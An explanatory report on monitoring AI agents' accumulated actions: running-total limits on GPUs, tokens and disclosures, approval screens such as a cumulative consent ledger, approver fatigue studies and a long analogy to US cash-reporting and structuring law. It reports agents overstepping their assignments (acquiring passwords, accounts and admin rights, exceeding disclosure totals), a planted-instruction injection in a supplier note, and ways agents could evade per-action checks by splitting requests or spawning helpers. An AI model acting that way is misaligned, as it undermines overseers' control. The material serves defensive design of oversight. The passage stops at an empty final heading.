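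The researchers also audited Claude Sonnet 4.6 to see whether a capable model would break the purpose rule. In 80 scheduling runs that varied only the hidden reason, they found no sign that the reason affected the offers. The true rate of such an effect could still be as high as 3.7%, at 95% confidence. In ten further runs, the model refused a planted instruction to forward its output to the wrong recipient, and in another ten it kept within a narrow limit on what it could share. Because each of these tests had only ten runs, the true failure rate in either could be as high as 26%, at the same confidence level.

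The first analysis of the scheduling runs appeared to show a leak. When the researchers checked the raw outputs, they found that the model had offered the same slots in both conditions and that their software had counted a difference in wording as a leak. Anyone who compares runs has to decide in advance which differences matter, because a language model rarely words two answers exactly the same way.

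### Limits on totals

The impossibility result is about what an agent's disclosures depend on. It does not apply to how much an agent acquires during a run, because a monitor can work that out from the run alone.

Let *h*ₜ be the number of GPUs the reporting agent holds after step *t*, and suppose the rule is that *h*ₜ ≤ 12 at every step. A violation occurs at the first step that takes the number above 12, so a finite trace proves it, and giving the GPUs back later does not undo it. The rule is therefore a safety property, and a monitor can enforce it by storing only the current value of *h*ₜ. The monitor adds a job's GPUs when the job starts, subtracts them when the job ends, and refuses any start that would bring the total above 12. The agent could run three of its 4-GPU jobs at once, and the monitor would refuse a fourth until one of them finished.

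A monitor can do this calculation without knowing what the agent would have done in other circumstances, so it can hold an agent to three tokens even if it can't establish why the agent tried to get a fourth. Explaining why an agent acquired something often requires that knowledge, and an investigator may have to rerun the task under changed conditions to get it. The same is true of a question Xu mentions, whether a model behaves differently when it believes somebody is observing it.

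Memory is not much of an obstacle either, because a monitor enforcing a limit on a total never has to store a number above that limit. A list of tokens also has a maximum length if the agent may hold only so many. Schneider points out that some other safety properties do require unlimited storage, such as a rule that a value must always equal the sum of all its earlier values.

Pandey and colleagues' most direct test of totals used another calendar task, in which the user had consented to a certain total amount of disclosure. Each disclosure passed the local check, but together they could exceed that amount. The researchers ran agents based on two models 60 times under each of three guards. The table shows how many runs exceeded the total.

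| Guard | Qwen3-30B | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Check of each action against the declared purpose | 20 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Limit on cumulative disclosure | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

The difference between 22 and 20 is well within chance, so checking each action against the purpose had no measurable effect, as one would expect if every action served the purpose. The zero for the cumulative limit was almost guaranteed, because the guard enforced the same limit that the experiment used to count failures. Pandey and colleagues therefore treat the zero as confirmation that the guard worked as designed.

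The cumulative limit blocked nothing in 60 harmless runs or in 60 runs of another control task, although the true blocking rate could be as high as 4.9% in each. The researchers do not report whether the Qwen agent could still complete its task after the guard refused a disclosure. Gemma-4 never exceeded the limit even without a guard, so not every agent oversteps when no limit is enforced. The experiment counted what agents gave away, not what they obtained, but a monitor would add up tokens or GPUs in the same way.

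A similar approach can limit what an agent reads. *FactGate* (2026) describes a gateway between an agent and a database that tracks how much data the agent has seen and refuses queries that would exceed a budget. A pilot of 36 runs on a table of ten expenses compared the gateway with ordinary access rules, which do not track this. Under both controls, the agent began by counting the rows and then asked for all of them. The gateway's refusal added one step, did not make the agent's answer less accurate, and kept the agent from seeing rows it did not need. Ten rows is a very easy case, but the pilot shows that an agent may ask for much more than its task requires simply because that is the convenient way to begin.

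### What a running total depends on

Adding up what an agent has acquired is simple, but a monitor can count only what reaches it. Schneider warns that a rule against sending messages works only if its author has identified every way of sending one, including some "buried deep within the bowels of the target". A monitor that counted only requests to a company's own token service would have missed nearly all the passwords, accounts and helpers that agents acquired in the earlier cases. The owner can usually count money and GPUs because a bank or a job scheduler has to process each request, but a copied password passes through no such system until somebody uses it.

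The agent must also be unable to change the count. Schneider requires the monitor to be isolated from the program it controls. OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights over the package store, so they could have tampered with a count of their activity kept there.

A third condition is that the monitor can prevent the violation. Schneider gives the example of a rule that nobody may wait more than a certain number of seconds for a resource. This rule is a safety property, but a monitor cannot enforce it by stopping the program, because time keeps passing. Basin and colleagues refine the theory by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

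Spending on rented computers raises the same difficulty. If an agent starts a machine that costs $10 an hour, the machine keeps running and adding to the bill even after the agent is stopped. To keep spending under $100, a monitor that approves or refuses the agent's requests must also be able to shut the machine down, or it must require a fixed end time for each machine and deduct the full cost from the budget at the start.

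Some sensible instructions are not safety properties as written. In the revised request, the manager asked the reporting agent to "delete any tokens afterwards". The agent could always delete them later, so no finite record of its actions can prove that it has disobeyed. Clarkson and Schneider call a rule that requires something good to happen eventually a liveness property. The manager can solve this by asking the agent to delete the tokens before it reports that the work is finished, because a monitor can then hold back the report until the tokens are gone. If the manager instead sets a deadline of one hour, the monitor needs the power to revoke the tokens itself, since stopping the agent would leave them valid.

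A limit on average use is also hard to enforce by stopping an agent in time, because later runs with low use can bring the average back down. A cap on total use avoids this problem because later runs can't lower the total, but someone still has to choose the cap.

### Totals across runs and agents

An agent that runs every night can accumulate lasting tokens for years without exceeding a limit of one token per run. Clarkson and Schneider analyse a comparable case, in which a system splits a secret into *k* pieces that together reveal it. If each run releases a different piece, no single run reveals the secret, but *k* runs together do. A rule that the system must never release all *k* pieces across its runs is a *k*-safety hyperproperty, so a monitor that starts each run with an empty record cannot enforce it.

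Joining the records removes this obstacle. Clarkson and Schneider prove that any *k*-safety hyperproperty becomes an ordinary safety property if one treats *k* copies of the system, running side by side, as a single system. For tokens, it is enough to treat successive nights as one long run and carry the count over, so that the thirtieth token appears in the same trace as the first.

Joined records are less useful in the calendar case. Even a full year's record would show the violation only if it happened to contain two requests with the same free slots and different hidden reasons. An auditor would usually have to create the second run deliberately, in a copy of the system where no invitation reaches a real person. Adding up tokens requires only the records of what the agent has already obtained.

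Several agents can also jointly break a rule that each one obeys on its own. Kaptein and colleagues describe a bank that must keep its advisers' knowledge of pending deals away from its traders. An advisory agent with access to deal data gives a trading agent a task and may get back related information, which it then holds alongside the restricted data. Neither agent has broken a rule that applies to it alone, so the bank has to examine both traces to find the breach. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* (Stein, Brown and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that judges that score each trace separately miss some failures that an auditor can find by searching many traces together.

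A joint record must also be current when an action takes effect. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a team that may spend 10 credits a day and has already spent 9. Two of its agents each ask to transfer 1 credit, from different accounts. The software checks both requests before either transfer goes through, finds 9 credits spent each time, and approves both. The two transfers bring the day's spending to 11 credits. Both checks were correct when the software made them, but the first transfer made the second approval out of date.

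Likewise, if the reporting agent and its helpers share a limit of 12 GPUs and are using 8, two helpers that each request 4 at the same moment can take the total to 16, because each request fits the limit when checked alone. A check can also go out of date while a request waits hours for a person to approve it.

A simple remedy is to handle one request at a time, from the check until the action is complete. This keeps the total correct, but it also makes unrelated requests wait. Peng and Wu built a prototype, MasuGate, that protects only the budget or stock an action depends on. It requires the result to be the same as if the requests had arrived one after another and the software had judged each against the total immediately before it took effect. In a scripted purchasing test without a language model, MasuGate avoided the violations that occurred with two existing products, Microsoft's Agent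 Governance Toolkit and Omnigent. Both products keep running totals of some costs, Microsoft's for each agent and Omnigent's for each session or each user's day. Whether these totals stay correct when several agents act at once depends on how a company connects the product to the systems that carry out the actions.

Dividing the allowance among the agents in advance makes a shared count unnecessary. Schneider notes that enforcement takes less overhead when each part of a distributed system can apply its own rule. With a total of 12 GPUs, three agents could each have a fixed limit of 4, and no combination of permitted requests would exceed the total. However, the other agents couldn't use GPUs that one agent left idle. The division also fails if an agent can start a helper that receives a new allowance.

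### What existing safeguards cover

Pandey and colleagues compared six published safeguards using eight types of violation, which they derived from the five parts of their policy. They arranged monitoring designs in levels, each adding to the information available at the level below. The lowest level has only the current action. Higher levels add the user's intent, the sources of data, consent for each action, running totals of consent and, at the top, comparisons between separate runs.

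None of the six safeguards reaches the top level, so all of them miss the calendar violation. The results for cumulative consent, where a safeguard must keep a running total, matter more for acquisition. Approving each tool call covers none of the eight violation types, and three more elaborate designs, Task Shield, RTBAS and CaMeL, also miss cumulative consent. Fides and SAFEFLOW are credited with covering seven types, including cumulative consent. A single trace can reveal this kind of violation, so the other four could catch it by storing a total, without comparing runs.

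The researchers based this comparison on published descriptions and did not run any of the six systems. They deliberately placed each system at the highest level its design could support. They ran only guards they had set up themselves, including one in LangGraph, a common framework for building agents. The LangGraph guard approved every step in both versions of the calendar case.

The theoretical part has a similar limitation. A solver searched for violations that each level of monitoring would miss, and its results matched those of a complete search in all 72 combinations of level and type. This agreement rules out many programming mistakes, but it doesn't show that the models resemble a company's real systems. The tasks were artificial, and the models were small enough to search completely.

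The credit given to Fides and SAFEFLOW for keeping running totals is particularly uncertain. Pandey and colleagues place both systems near the top of the ladder because they label data and track those labels across different parts of a system. The ladder assumes that each level includes everything below it, so both also get credit for running totals. But a system could track where data came from well without adding up how much an agent has disclosed or obtained.

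## Showing an approver the accumulated effect

A monitor that records an agent's earlier steps can either block an action itself or show the record to a person and let them decide. The second option suits assignments too vague to contain a limit. However, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the typical approval prompt in current products is a raw command on a single line. An approver who sees only that line cannot recognise an accumulated violation, just as a check without memory cannot.

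*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* proposes a different approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It shows the approver what the next action would cause when combined with the earlier ones.

### A file built from the wrong data

In the main example, an agent checks a company's supplier invoices against the company's records. The user lets it share "summary totals only" with an outside auditor. A supplier's note contains planted instructions, and the agent follows them by copying raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for approval to send report.csv to the auditor. The agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. The approver can't tell that sending the file would break the user's rule without knowing what it contains or how the agent made it.

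The ledger gets this information from a recorder that the agent cannot alter. The recorder logs each tool call with its actual arguments and effects, and ignores the agent's own account of its work. A monitor then links each file to the files it came from. If the agent writes a file *z*′ from inputs *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, then

*L*(*z*′) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*ₖ),

where *L*(*z*) is the ancestry of *z*, meaning all the sources it may draw on. The raw invoices are therefore in the ancestry of report.csv, and would stay in the ancestry of any copy. The monitor keeps an input's ancestry even if none of its content reached the new file, so that it never silently drops a sensitive source.

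Tracing the file's ancestry would not be enough to judge the invoice case, because a correct file of totals also comes from the raw rows. The monitor also has to check how the agent made the file and compare that with what the user said.

Before a consequential action, the monitor returns "unknown" if its record is too incomplete to judge the action, "violation" if the effect would break the user's policy, and "allowed" otherwise. The "unknown" verdict matters because a file of unrecorded origin may be harmless or may contain every invoice. Without that verdict, the monitor would have to allow the action despite the gaps in its record or report a violation without evidence.

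The screen shows the approver the user's restriction, quoted directly, the exact file and recipient, and a statement that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows" and would go to the auditor. It links to the log entries that support this statement but does not show the verdict.

Tracking ancestry is a form of information-flow control, which *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes as an increasingly common defence for agents. It can make many mistakes. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested Fides, one of the systems that Pandey and colleagues credited with running totals, on 400 scenarios. Fides raised 106 false alarms and missed 92 cases in which information had spread. It treats a path from a source to an action as strong evidence that information travelled along it, even when the agent read something and did not use it. It missed cases where the agent reworded the information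 or used it in a later session. A newer tracker, NeuroTaint, raised 16 false alarms and missed 13 cases on the same test.

### How carefully people approve

A better screen helps only if people read it. By August 2026, Claude Code users were approving 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of those prompts probably concerned safe commands, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless. But Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

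Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The company published these results to explain why it was making that check the default. The testers were also not risking their own projects. Still, the danger was visible in the prompt, so this test was easier than the invoice file.

A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, prompts showed a command but not its effect on the files.

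The decline in attention after many prompts is known as approval fatigue. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for it among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of the reviewers' experience. Approval of code written by people did not rise over the same months. However, the agents' code may have improved, which would make approving more of it reasonable, and Yu and colleagues did not measure its quality directly. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also found a change in reviewers' behaviour, but not the expected decline in the language of their reviews.

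Fatigue doesn't explain every bad approval. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assignment. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach. Another group first wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts but blocked 39.6% of the overreach. They had set 81% of their rules to "ask", and when prompted about an overreaching action, they approved it two-thirds of the time.

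If fatigue were the main problem, fewer prompts should have led to more refusals. The comparison is imperfect, because Yan recruited part of the rule-writing group separately. Some approvals may also have been sensible. A traveller who accepts an unrequested offer of $12 insurance may want it, and in that case has authorised the purchase.

A clearer display can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 people a redesigned record of an agent's work. The participants found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed 36 people working with a coding agent, who were often highly confident while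 missing defects that no failed test had revealed.

Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This is more encouraging for the ledger because people evidently do not approve everything by reflex, though they may reject a plan merely because they prefer another approach.

### Four approval screens compared

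The ledger's designers tested it on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer used one of four screens and made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests, for a total of 960. The full log and the ledger contained the same facts, so comparing them separates the effect of better organisation from that of more information.

| Screen | Information shown | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
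|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | Also the tool's exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | Also the user's restriction and all events in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | Same facts as the log, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the information at all. After adjustment for differences between people and scenarios, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the full log. The 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so the ledger may be no safer than the log. The evidence that the ledger is faster is somewhat stronger, though the interval for that difference only just excludes zero.

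The ledger did not help when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. Volunteers approved seven of 30 such requests with each screen. The numbers are small, but a summary should save the most work in these cases. The designers suspect that a one-sentence summary is too compressed for these cases and suggest a diagram or a step-by-step explanation instead.

People using the more informative screens also refused more legitimate requests. There would be more of these refusals in ordinary use, where unsafe requests are much rarer than in the study. If one request in 100 were unsafe and people kept approving at the rates in the table, replacing the plain prompt with the ledger would prevent about 31 unsafe approvals in 10,000 requests and cause about 580 more refusals of legitimate ones. People who rarely see a violation would probably become less suspicious, which would reduce both effects.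 The sessions lasted about 20 minutes, which is too short to measure how long the ledger would hold people's attention.

### The monitor without a reviewer

The volunteers' study assumed that the statements on the ledger's screen were correct. In real use, the monitor has to work them out. In a separate test, it detected 107 of 120 violations (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It also raised five false alarms on 120 harmless actions.

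The researchers then let the monitor block violations and unknowns without asking anyone. They ran two small agents, each on 120 tasks containing an attack. The number of runs with unsafe effects fell from 52 to six (43.3% to 5.0%) for the agent based on Llama-3.1-8B, and from 58 to seven (48.3% to 5.8%) for the one based on Qwen3-8B. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks.

The complete monitor detected 69 of 80 cumulative violations, compared with 48 without the links between files and 16 without any memory of earlier steps. Without the user's restriction to compare against, it detected 30 and raised three times as many false alarms. With an incomplete event log, it detected 51, and blocking every unknown then lowered the completion rate on harmless tasks to 76.7%. The results with an incomplete log are the most worrying for real companies, whose tools may not record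 everything an agent does. The attacks came from only 24 templates, and a more capable agent might produce longer chains.

With the Llama agent, automatic blocking let through about 12% of the unsafe effects that would otherwise have occurred, whereas volunteers using the ledger approved 24% of unsafe requests. The two tests used different cases, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that software should enforce a clear restriction without asking a person for approval. The designers propose sending people the unknown cases instead, with an explanation of what evidence is missing, but they have not tested how well people would judge these cases.

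### The agent's fourth token

The ledger tracks what agents do with data. It could also track what they hold, though the study did not test this. Suppose the reporting agent still has its three tokens and requests another, for the customer records. An ordinary prompt would show the approver only the request to create that token. A ledger could also show the assignment, "Speed up the report", and that the agent already has three working tokens, so a fourth would give it lasting access to four systems.

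The calculation would have to change because an agent's holdings, unlike a file's ancestry, shrink when a token expires or a job ends. The monitor would need to record those events too, or it would soon overstate what the agent has.

A missing limit is a harder problem. The invoice user ruled out everything except totals, but the manager never said how many tokens were too many, so the monitor would return "allowed" for the fourth token and the fortieth. The screen could still help, because an approver may recognise an excessive number without having set a limit beforehand.

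An older experiment with phones offers some support for this. Almuhimedi, Schaub and colleagues (2015), in *Your Location has been Shared 5,398 Times!*, gave 23 people a tool for restricting what their apps could access. According to Spice (2015), in *Study Shows People Act To Protect Privacy*, the participants stopped making changes after a few days. They then began receiving daily messages with a count of how many times apps had accessed their data, and blocked another 122 permissions in eight days. Everyone received the count, so a reminder without it might have worked as well. The count also covered how often apps used their access rather than how much access they held.

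Research on reviewing employees' access is less encouraging. *To Authorize or Not Authorize* (Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov, 2014) tested a new display of people's existing rights against two commercial products with 340 participants. The new display made reviewers more efficient in five of seven tasks, but more accurate in only one and less accurate in another.

If someone can define a forbidden combination in advance, software can check each request against what the requester already has, without relying on the approver to notice a conflict. Microsoft offers such a check for employees. If a company marks its accounting and sales roles as incompatible, a person who has one cannot request the other.

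Merely adding a running total to every prompt would not reduce fatigue. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes asking for approval less often. Each agent would have a budget that refills over time, and extra rights would use it up for as long as the agent held them. They would use it up faster if the rights were more powerful, if the agent requested them repeatedly, or if it came closer to a forbidden combination. In the paper's example, the agent must never combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out. If it has two of the three, all its extra rights use up the budget three times as fast.

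Parkinson and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation in which planted text misleads an agent into requesting access to private code repositories, one a minute. The system grants eight, but the budget cannot cover a ninth. The owner then receives a single request for 22 repositories, which looks far more suspicious than 22 separate requests for one. With the same approach, the reporting agent's manager would get one question about 40 GPUs instead of ten questions about 4 each. Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate the idea and have not tested it with real agents or owners.

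They also point out that a system issuing credentials can measure only the rights it has issued, so a screen showing a "fourth token" would leave out any password the agent had copied. As the ledger's "unknown" verdict suggests, the screen could instead show "at least four" and list the places the monitor cannot check. Without that warning, the precise number could reassure an approver who would otherwise have asked what else the agent could use.

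## Bank reporting rules and a ledger of what an agent holds

Companies have little experience running agents under budgets like the one Parkinson and colleagues simulated. But for decades US law has required banks to add up a customer's cash transactions and report large totals, even when each transaction is small and legal.

### Adding up a day's cash

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires banks to report large cash transactions and lets the Treasury set the threshold. In 1972, the Treasury required reports of transactions over $10,000. Each report identifies the person handling the cash and anyone they are acting for. The rule gives investigators information but doesn't block the transaction.

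A customer could easily avoid a limit on single transactions by splitting a transaction in two. In 1987 the Treasury therefore began requiring banks to combine related transactions, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by Congress's audit agency, the GAO. The current rule, *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are "by or on behalf of any person" and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. Transactions at all of the bank's domestic branches count toward that total.

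If a shop owner deposits $6,000 in cash at one branch and an employee deposits $5,000 in cash for the shop at another branch that afternoon, the bank must report the two deposits together, though it would not have to report either one alone. The bank totals cash in and cash out separately, so it would not have to report a $6,000 deposit and a $5,000 withdrawal.

A bank has to combine transactions only if it knows they are related, and banks differ in how closely they check. GAO found that one large bank records who is handling the cash for transactions of $500 or more, while three others do so only above $10,000. Under the casino rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 1021.313 Aggregation*, a casino counts as knowing about related transactions if any employee learns of them on the job, including from the casino's records. By that standard, OpenAI would have known about its agents' message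 board as soon as one team noticed it.

### Splitting deposits to avoid a report

The daily total covers only one day's cash at one bank. Someone with $18,000 in cash can deposit half on Monday and half on Tuesday, and no report is due. Congress made splitting transactions this way, called structuring, a crime in 1986. The U.S. Code's *§ 5324. Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* applies to anyone who does it "for the purpose of evading" the reporting requirement. The maximum sentence is usually five years in prison, but it is ten if the person also breaks another federal law or the structuring is part of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months.

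The best-known case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Reno casino $160,000 from playing blackjack and returned with $100,000 in cash. The casino told him that it had to report cash payments over $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque without a report. It provided a limousine and an employee to take him to nearby banks. When he learned that banks had to report too, he bought cheques for less than $10,000 each, all from different banks. No bank's total passed the limit, so only someone who could see all the purchases would have noticed the pattern.

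Ratzlaf admitted that he had meant to avoid the reports, but said he hadn't known that this was illegal. The law at the time punished only "willful" violations, and the Court decided by five votes to four that the government had to prove he knew he was breaking the law. It reasoned that splitting cash is not always sinister, since a small business owner might deposit $9,500 twice a week, instead of a larger sum once, to make a tax audit less likely.

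Congress removed the requirement of wilfulness that September. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*, prosecutors now need to prove only that the person acted to evade the reporting requirement. The business owner in the Court's example would therefore be committing a crime, while an owner who made identical deposits because the till held $9,500 would be doing nothing wrong. The bank's list of deposits would be the same for both owners, just as the reporting agent's ten approvals would look the same whatever the GPUs were for.

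### Reports based on suspicion

In 1992 Congress authorised a second kind of report, the suspicious activity report, which relies on the bank's judgement. A bank must file one if a transaction, or a group of them, involves at least $5,000 and the bank has reason to suspect, among other things, that someone designed it to avoid a currency report. The bank may consider deposits on different days together, even if the customer's total does not pass $10,000 on any of them. FinCEN (2025), the Treasury bureau that collects both kinds of report, clarified with the bank regulators that amounts near $10,000 require a report only if the bank has some other reason for suspicion.

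The two reports support each other. Police officials told GAO that criminals know about the $10,000 limit and change their behaviour to stay below it, which makes them more likely to be reported for structuring. About 1.3 million of the suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2023 concerned structuring, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2023* (2024).

The fixed limit produces many reports about lawful business. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 21.5 million currency reports and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports. Of the tax agency's criminal investigations that began with one of these filings, 9.2% began with a currency report and 89.3% with a suspicious activity report. Each suspicious activity report was therefore more than 40 times as likely as a currency report to start an investigation.

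Investigators mostly use currency reports to look up people they already suspect. In about two-thirds of the tax agency's new criminal investigations, the main subject appeared in a currency report. But GAO found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's portal to open only about 5.4% of the 167 million currency reports filed from 2014 to 2023. Some agencies also search copies on their own systems, but a 2023 count that included most of those searches still came to less than 3% of the decade's reports.

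This is partly because the Treasury has never raised the limit. If it had been adjusted for inflation, the limit would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and at least 90% of the reports would have been unnecessary. A limit of 8 GPUs would also represent more computing power as processors became faster, so somebody would have to review it.

Police worry that a higher limit would deprive them of information. The IRS, the US tax agency, points out that the currency reports used in its criminal investigations have median amounts of $12,000 to $12,543. Most currency reports are small, however, so these medians don't show that small reports are especially useful. GAO cited an earlier FinCEN analysis, which found that doubling the limit would have eliminated 65% of currency reports. The Treasury is now considering higher limits for both kinds of report, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML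 Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

### A ledger for the reporting agent

An organisation could keep a similar running total for an agent, with the difference that software can refuse a request before it takes effect. The following ledger is an illustration with invented limits. The reporting agent, which wants to run ten jobs of 4 GPUs each, has a limit of 4 GPUs per job and a new limit of 8 in total. If *d* is the number of GPUs a job requests, the software allows the job only if

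*d* ≤ 4 and Σ*d* ≤ 8,

where the sum covers the jobs already running and the new one. The ledger also records access tokens, and each job takes 20 minutes.

| Time | Event | GPUs held | Working tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | Agent requests a ten-minute token to copy the sales data | 0 | 1 | Allowed |
| 2:01 | Job 1 requests 4 GPUs | 4 | 1 | Allowed |
| 2:02 | Job 2 requests 4 GPUs | 8 | 1 | Allowed |
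| 2:03 | Job 3 requests 4 GPUs | 8 | 1 | Refused, as the total would be 12 |
| 2:10 | The token expires | 8 | 0 | Token removed from the total |
| 2:21 | Job 1 ends | 4 | 0 | 4 GPUs removed from the total |
| 2:22 | Job 3 requests 4 GPUs again | 8 | 0 | Allowed |

The third job passes the old check but fails the new one. Smaller requests would not help the agent, because the software would allow eight 1-GPU jobs and refuse the ninth. The agent can still finish the report, but with two jobs at a time it needs at least 100 minutes instead of 20.

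The job scheduler should report when a job has ended, because an agent that reported this itself could free up room in the ledger while its jobs kept running.

### Tokens that expire

Without an expiry date, a token may keep working for years. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on agents that keep information and permissions between tasks. It classifies 435 works and finds that researchers have focused more on how agents accumulate and retrieve information and permissions than on how agents give them up. It warns that a stored credential "can grant access long after the user intended it to lapse". The survey doesn't measure how often companies revoke tokens, but it suggests that designers will find less guidance on removing permissions than on adding them.

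Expiry dates limit how many working tokens an agent accumulates, even if nobody deletes old ones. If an agent creates *r* tokens a night and each works for *L* nights, the number of working tokens levels off at *r* × *L*. An agent that creates three tokens for each nightly report would have 90 working tokens after thirty nights if they never expired. It would never have more than 21 if they lasted a week, or three if they lasted a day.

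The 90 tokens would open only the same three systems as the first three, but they would be worse to have because each one can leak separately and somebody has to find and revoke them all. A useful ledger would therefore list both the systems an agent can enter and the tokens that let it in.

Short token lifetimes achieve little if the agent can replace each token as it expires. Its right to create tokens then gives it lasting access, so the ledger should record that right as a holding. The organisation could make the right end with the task. It should also keep each token in the ledger until the service that issued it stops accepting it, because another copy may still work after the agent deletes its own.

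### When two rights open a third

Cash amounts can simply be added, so $6,000 and $5,000 make $11,000, but two permissions together can allow something that neither allows alone. Suppose the reporting agent may read the company's encrypted backups, which include the payroll records, but doesn't have the key. A month later, it gets a key to check an unrelated sales archive, and the company has used the same key for the backups. The agent can now read the payroll records, although its list contains only the backup access and the key.

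Let *H* be the set of rights an agent holds and *R*(*H*) everything it can reach by using them. If *b* is the right to read the backups, *k* the key and *p* access to the payroll, then

*R*({*b*}) = {*b*}, *R*({*k*}) = {*k*}, but *R*({*b*, *k*}) = {*b*, *k*, *p*}.

Before granting a new right *x*, the software should therefore calculate *R*(*H* ∪ {*x*}) and refuse if the result includes anything the agent must not reach. It can calculate this from a list of rules such as "the backups and the key together give access to the payroll". It starts with the agent's current rights and *x*, adds whatever the rules allow, and repeats until nothing new appears. The process always ends if the list of possible rights is fixed.

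The order of requests no longer matters, because the software would refuse whichever the agent requested second, the key or the backups. It might also refuse a harmless request. If the agent needs the key for the sales archive, it would be better to encrypt the payroll with a different key.

The calculation misses any access that its rules don't cover. If a script the agent can read contained a forgotten password, the list would omit that password and everything it opens. When agents can create new accounts and helpers without limit, the general problem is as hard as the one Harrison and colleagues proved undecidable. A company can still test the combinations it knows about, but it should treat the result as the minimum an agent can reach.

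### Whose total to count

Bank rules count cash toward the totals of both the person who brings it in and the person it belongs to. A ledger could similarly total requests by the agent that makes them and by the manager or team the agent works for. It could also total them by run or by task, but each of these totals misses something.

A total for each run leaves out tokens the agent still holds from earlier runs. A total for each agent includes those tokens but leaves out what the agent's helpers hold. A total for each task includes the helpers, but a manager who splits one assignment into five tasks gets five allowances. Counting everything under the manager's name prevents this, but it mixes the nightly report with unrelated work.

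One large bank told GAO about currency reports that named more than 750 parties, and some investigators said that large combined reports mix unrelated transactions and hide the trail of money. A combined total of 400 GPUs for a team would be similarly hard to interpret.

The ledger can keep several totals and test each request against all of them. If *h*ᵍ is what group *g* already holds and *c*ᵍ is its limit, the software allows a request for *d* more only if

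*h*ᵍ + *d* ≤ *c*ᵍ for every group *g* that the request belongs to.

If the limit is 8 GPUs for each task and 16 for the manager, two tasks can use their full allowances at once, but a third has to wait, even though it has used nothing. These limits work only if every request, including those from helpers, is labeled with its task and its owner. In the July attack on Hugging Face, only a total for the whole set of tests would have combined the agents' gains.

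### Over what period

A limit on spending must specify a time period, unlike a limit on how many GPUs an agent holds at once. If an agent may spend $100 per calendar day, it can spend $100 just before midnight and another $100 just after. A limit of $100 over any 24 hours prevents this. Under either limit, an agent can still spend $36,500 in a year by spending $100 every day.

Currency law handles the same trade-off with more than one period. Banks add up transactions over one business day, which keeps the calculation simple. The ban on structuring has no fixed period, and the heavier sentence can depend on a total over 12 months. An agent's spending could likewise have a daily limit to catch sudden increases and a yearly limit to catch slow growth. Tokens don't need a period, because every token that still works should count, however old.

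### Exceptions for large tasks

Some tasks do need 40 GPUs. Currency reporting rules let banks exempt certain customers, including government agencies, listed companies and some other businesses that often handle cash. To exempt an unlisted business, a bank must file a form and check every year that the business still qualifies. Large and regional banks told GAO that they rarely exempt customers because doing so takes more time and carries more legal risk than filing the reports.

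Exceptions for agents could fail in the same way. If approval for 40 GPUs takes a day and splitting the work among five agents takes a minute, people will split the work. Administrators may also tire of requests and raise the limit for everyone.

An exception should therefore be quick to grant and end automatically. The manager could allow the sales report 40 GPUs for 30 minutes, after which the limit would return to 8. That is enough time for all ten jobs, and it leaves the limits on tokens unchanged. The ledger would record who granted the exception and for which task, so a reviewer could see whether exceptions had become routine.

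The Treasury is also considering whether reporting limits should depend on how long a bank has known a customer. A company might similarly set higher limits for an agent with a good record. But those higher limits should lapse when the agent's owner replaces the underlying model, even if the agent keeps its name, because the old model's record is weak evidence of how the new one will behave.

### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

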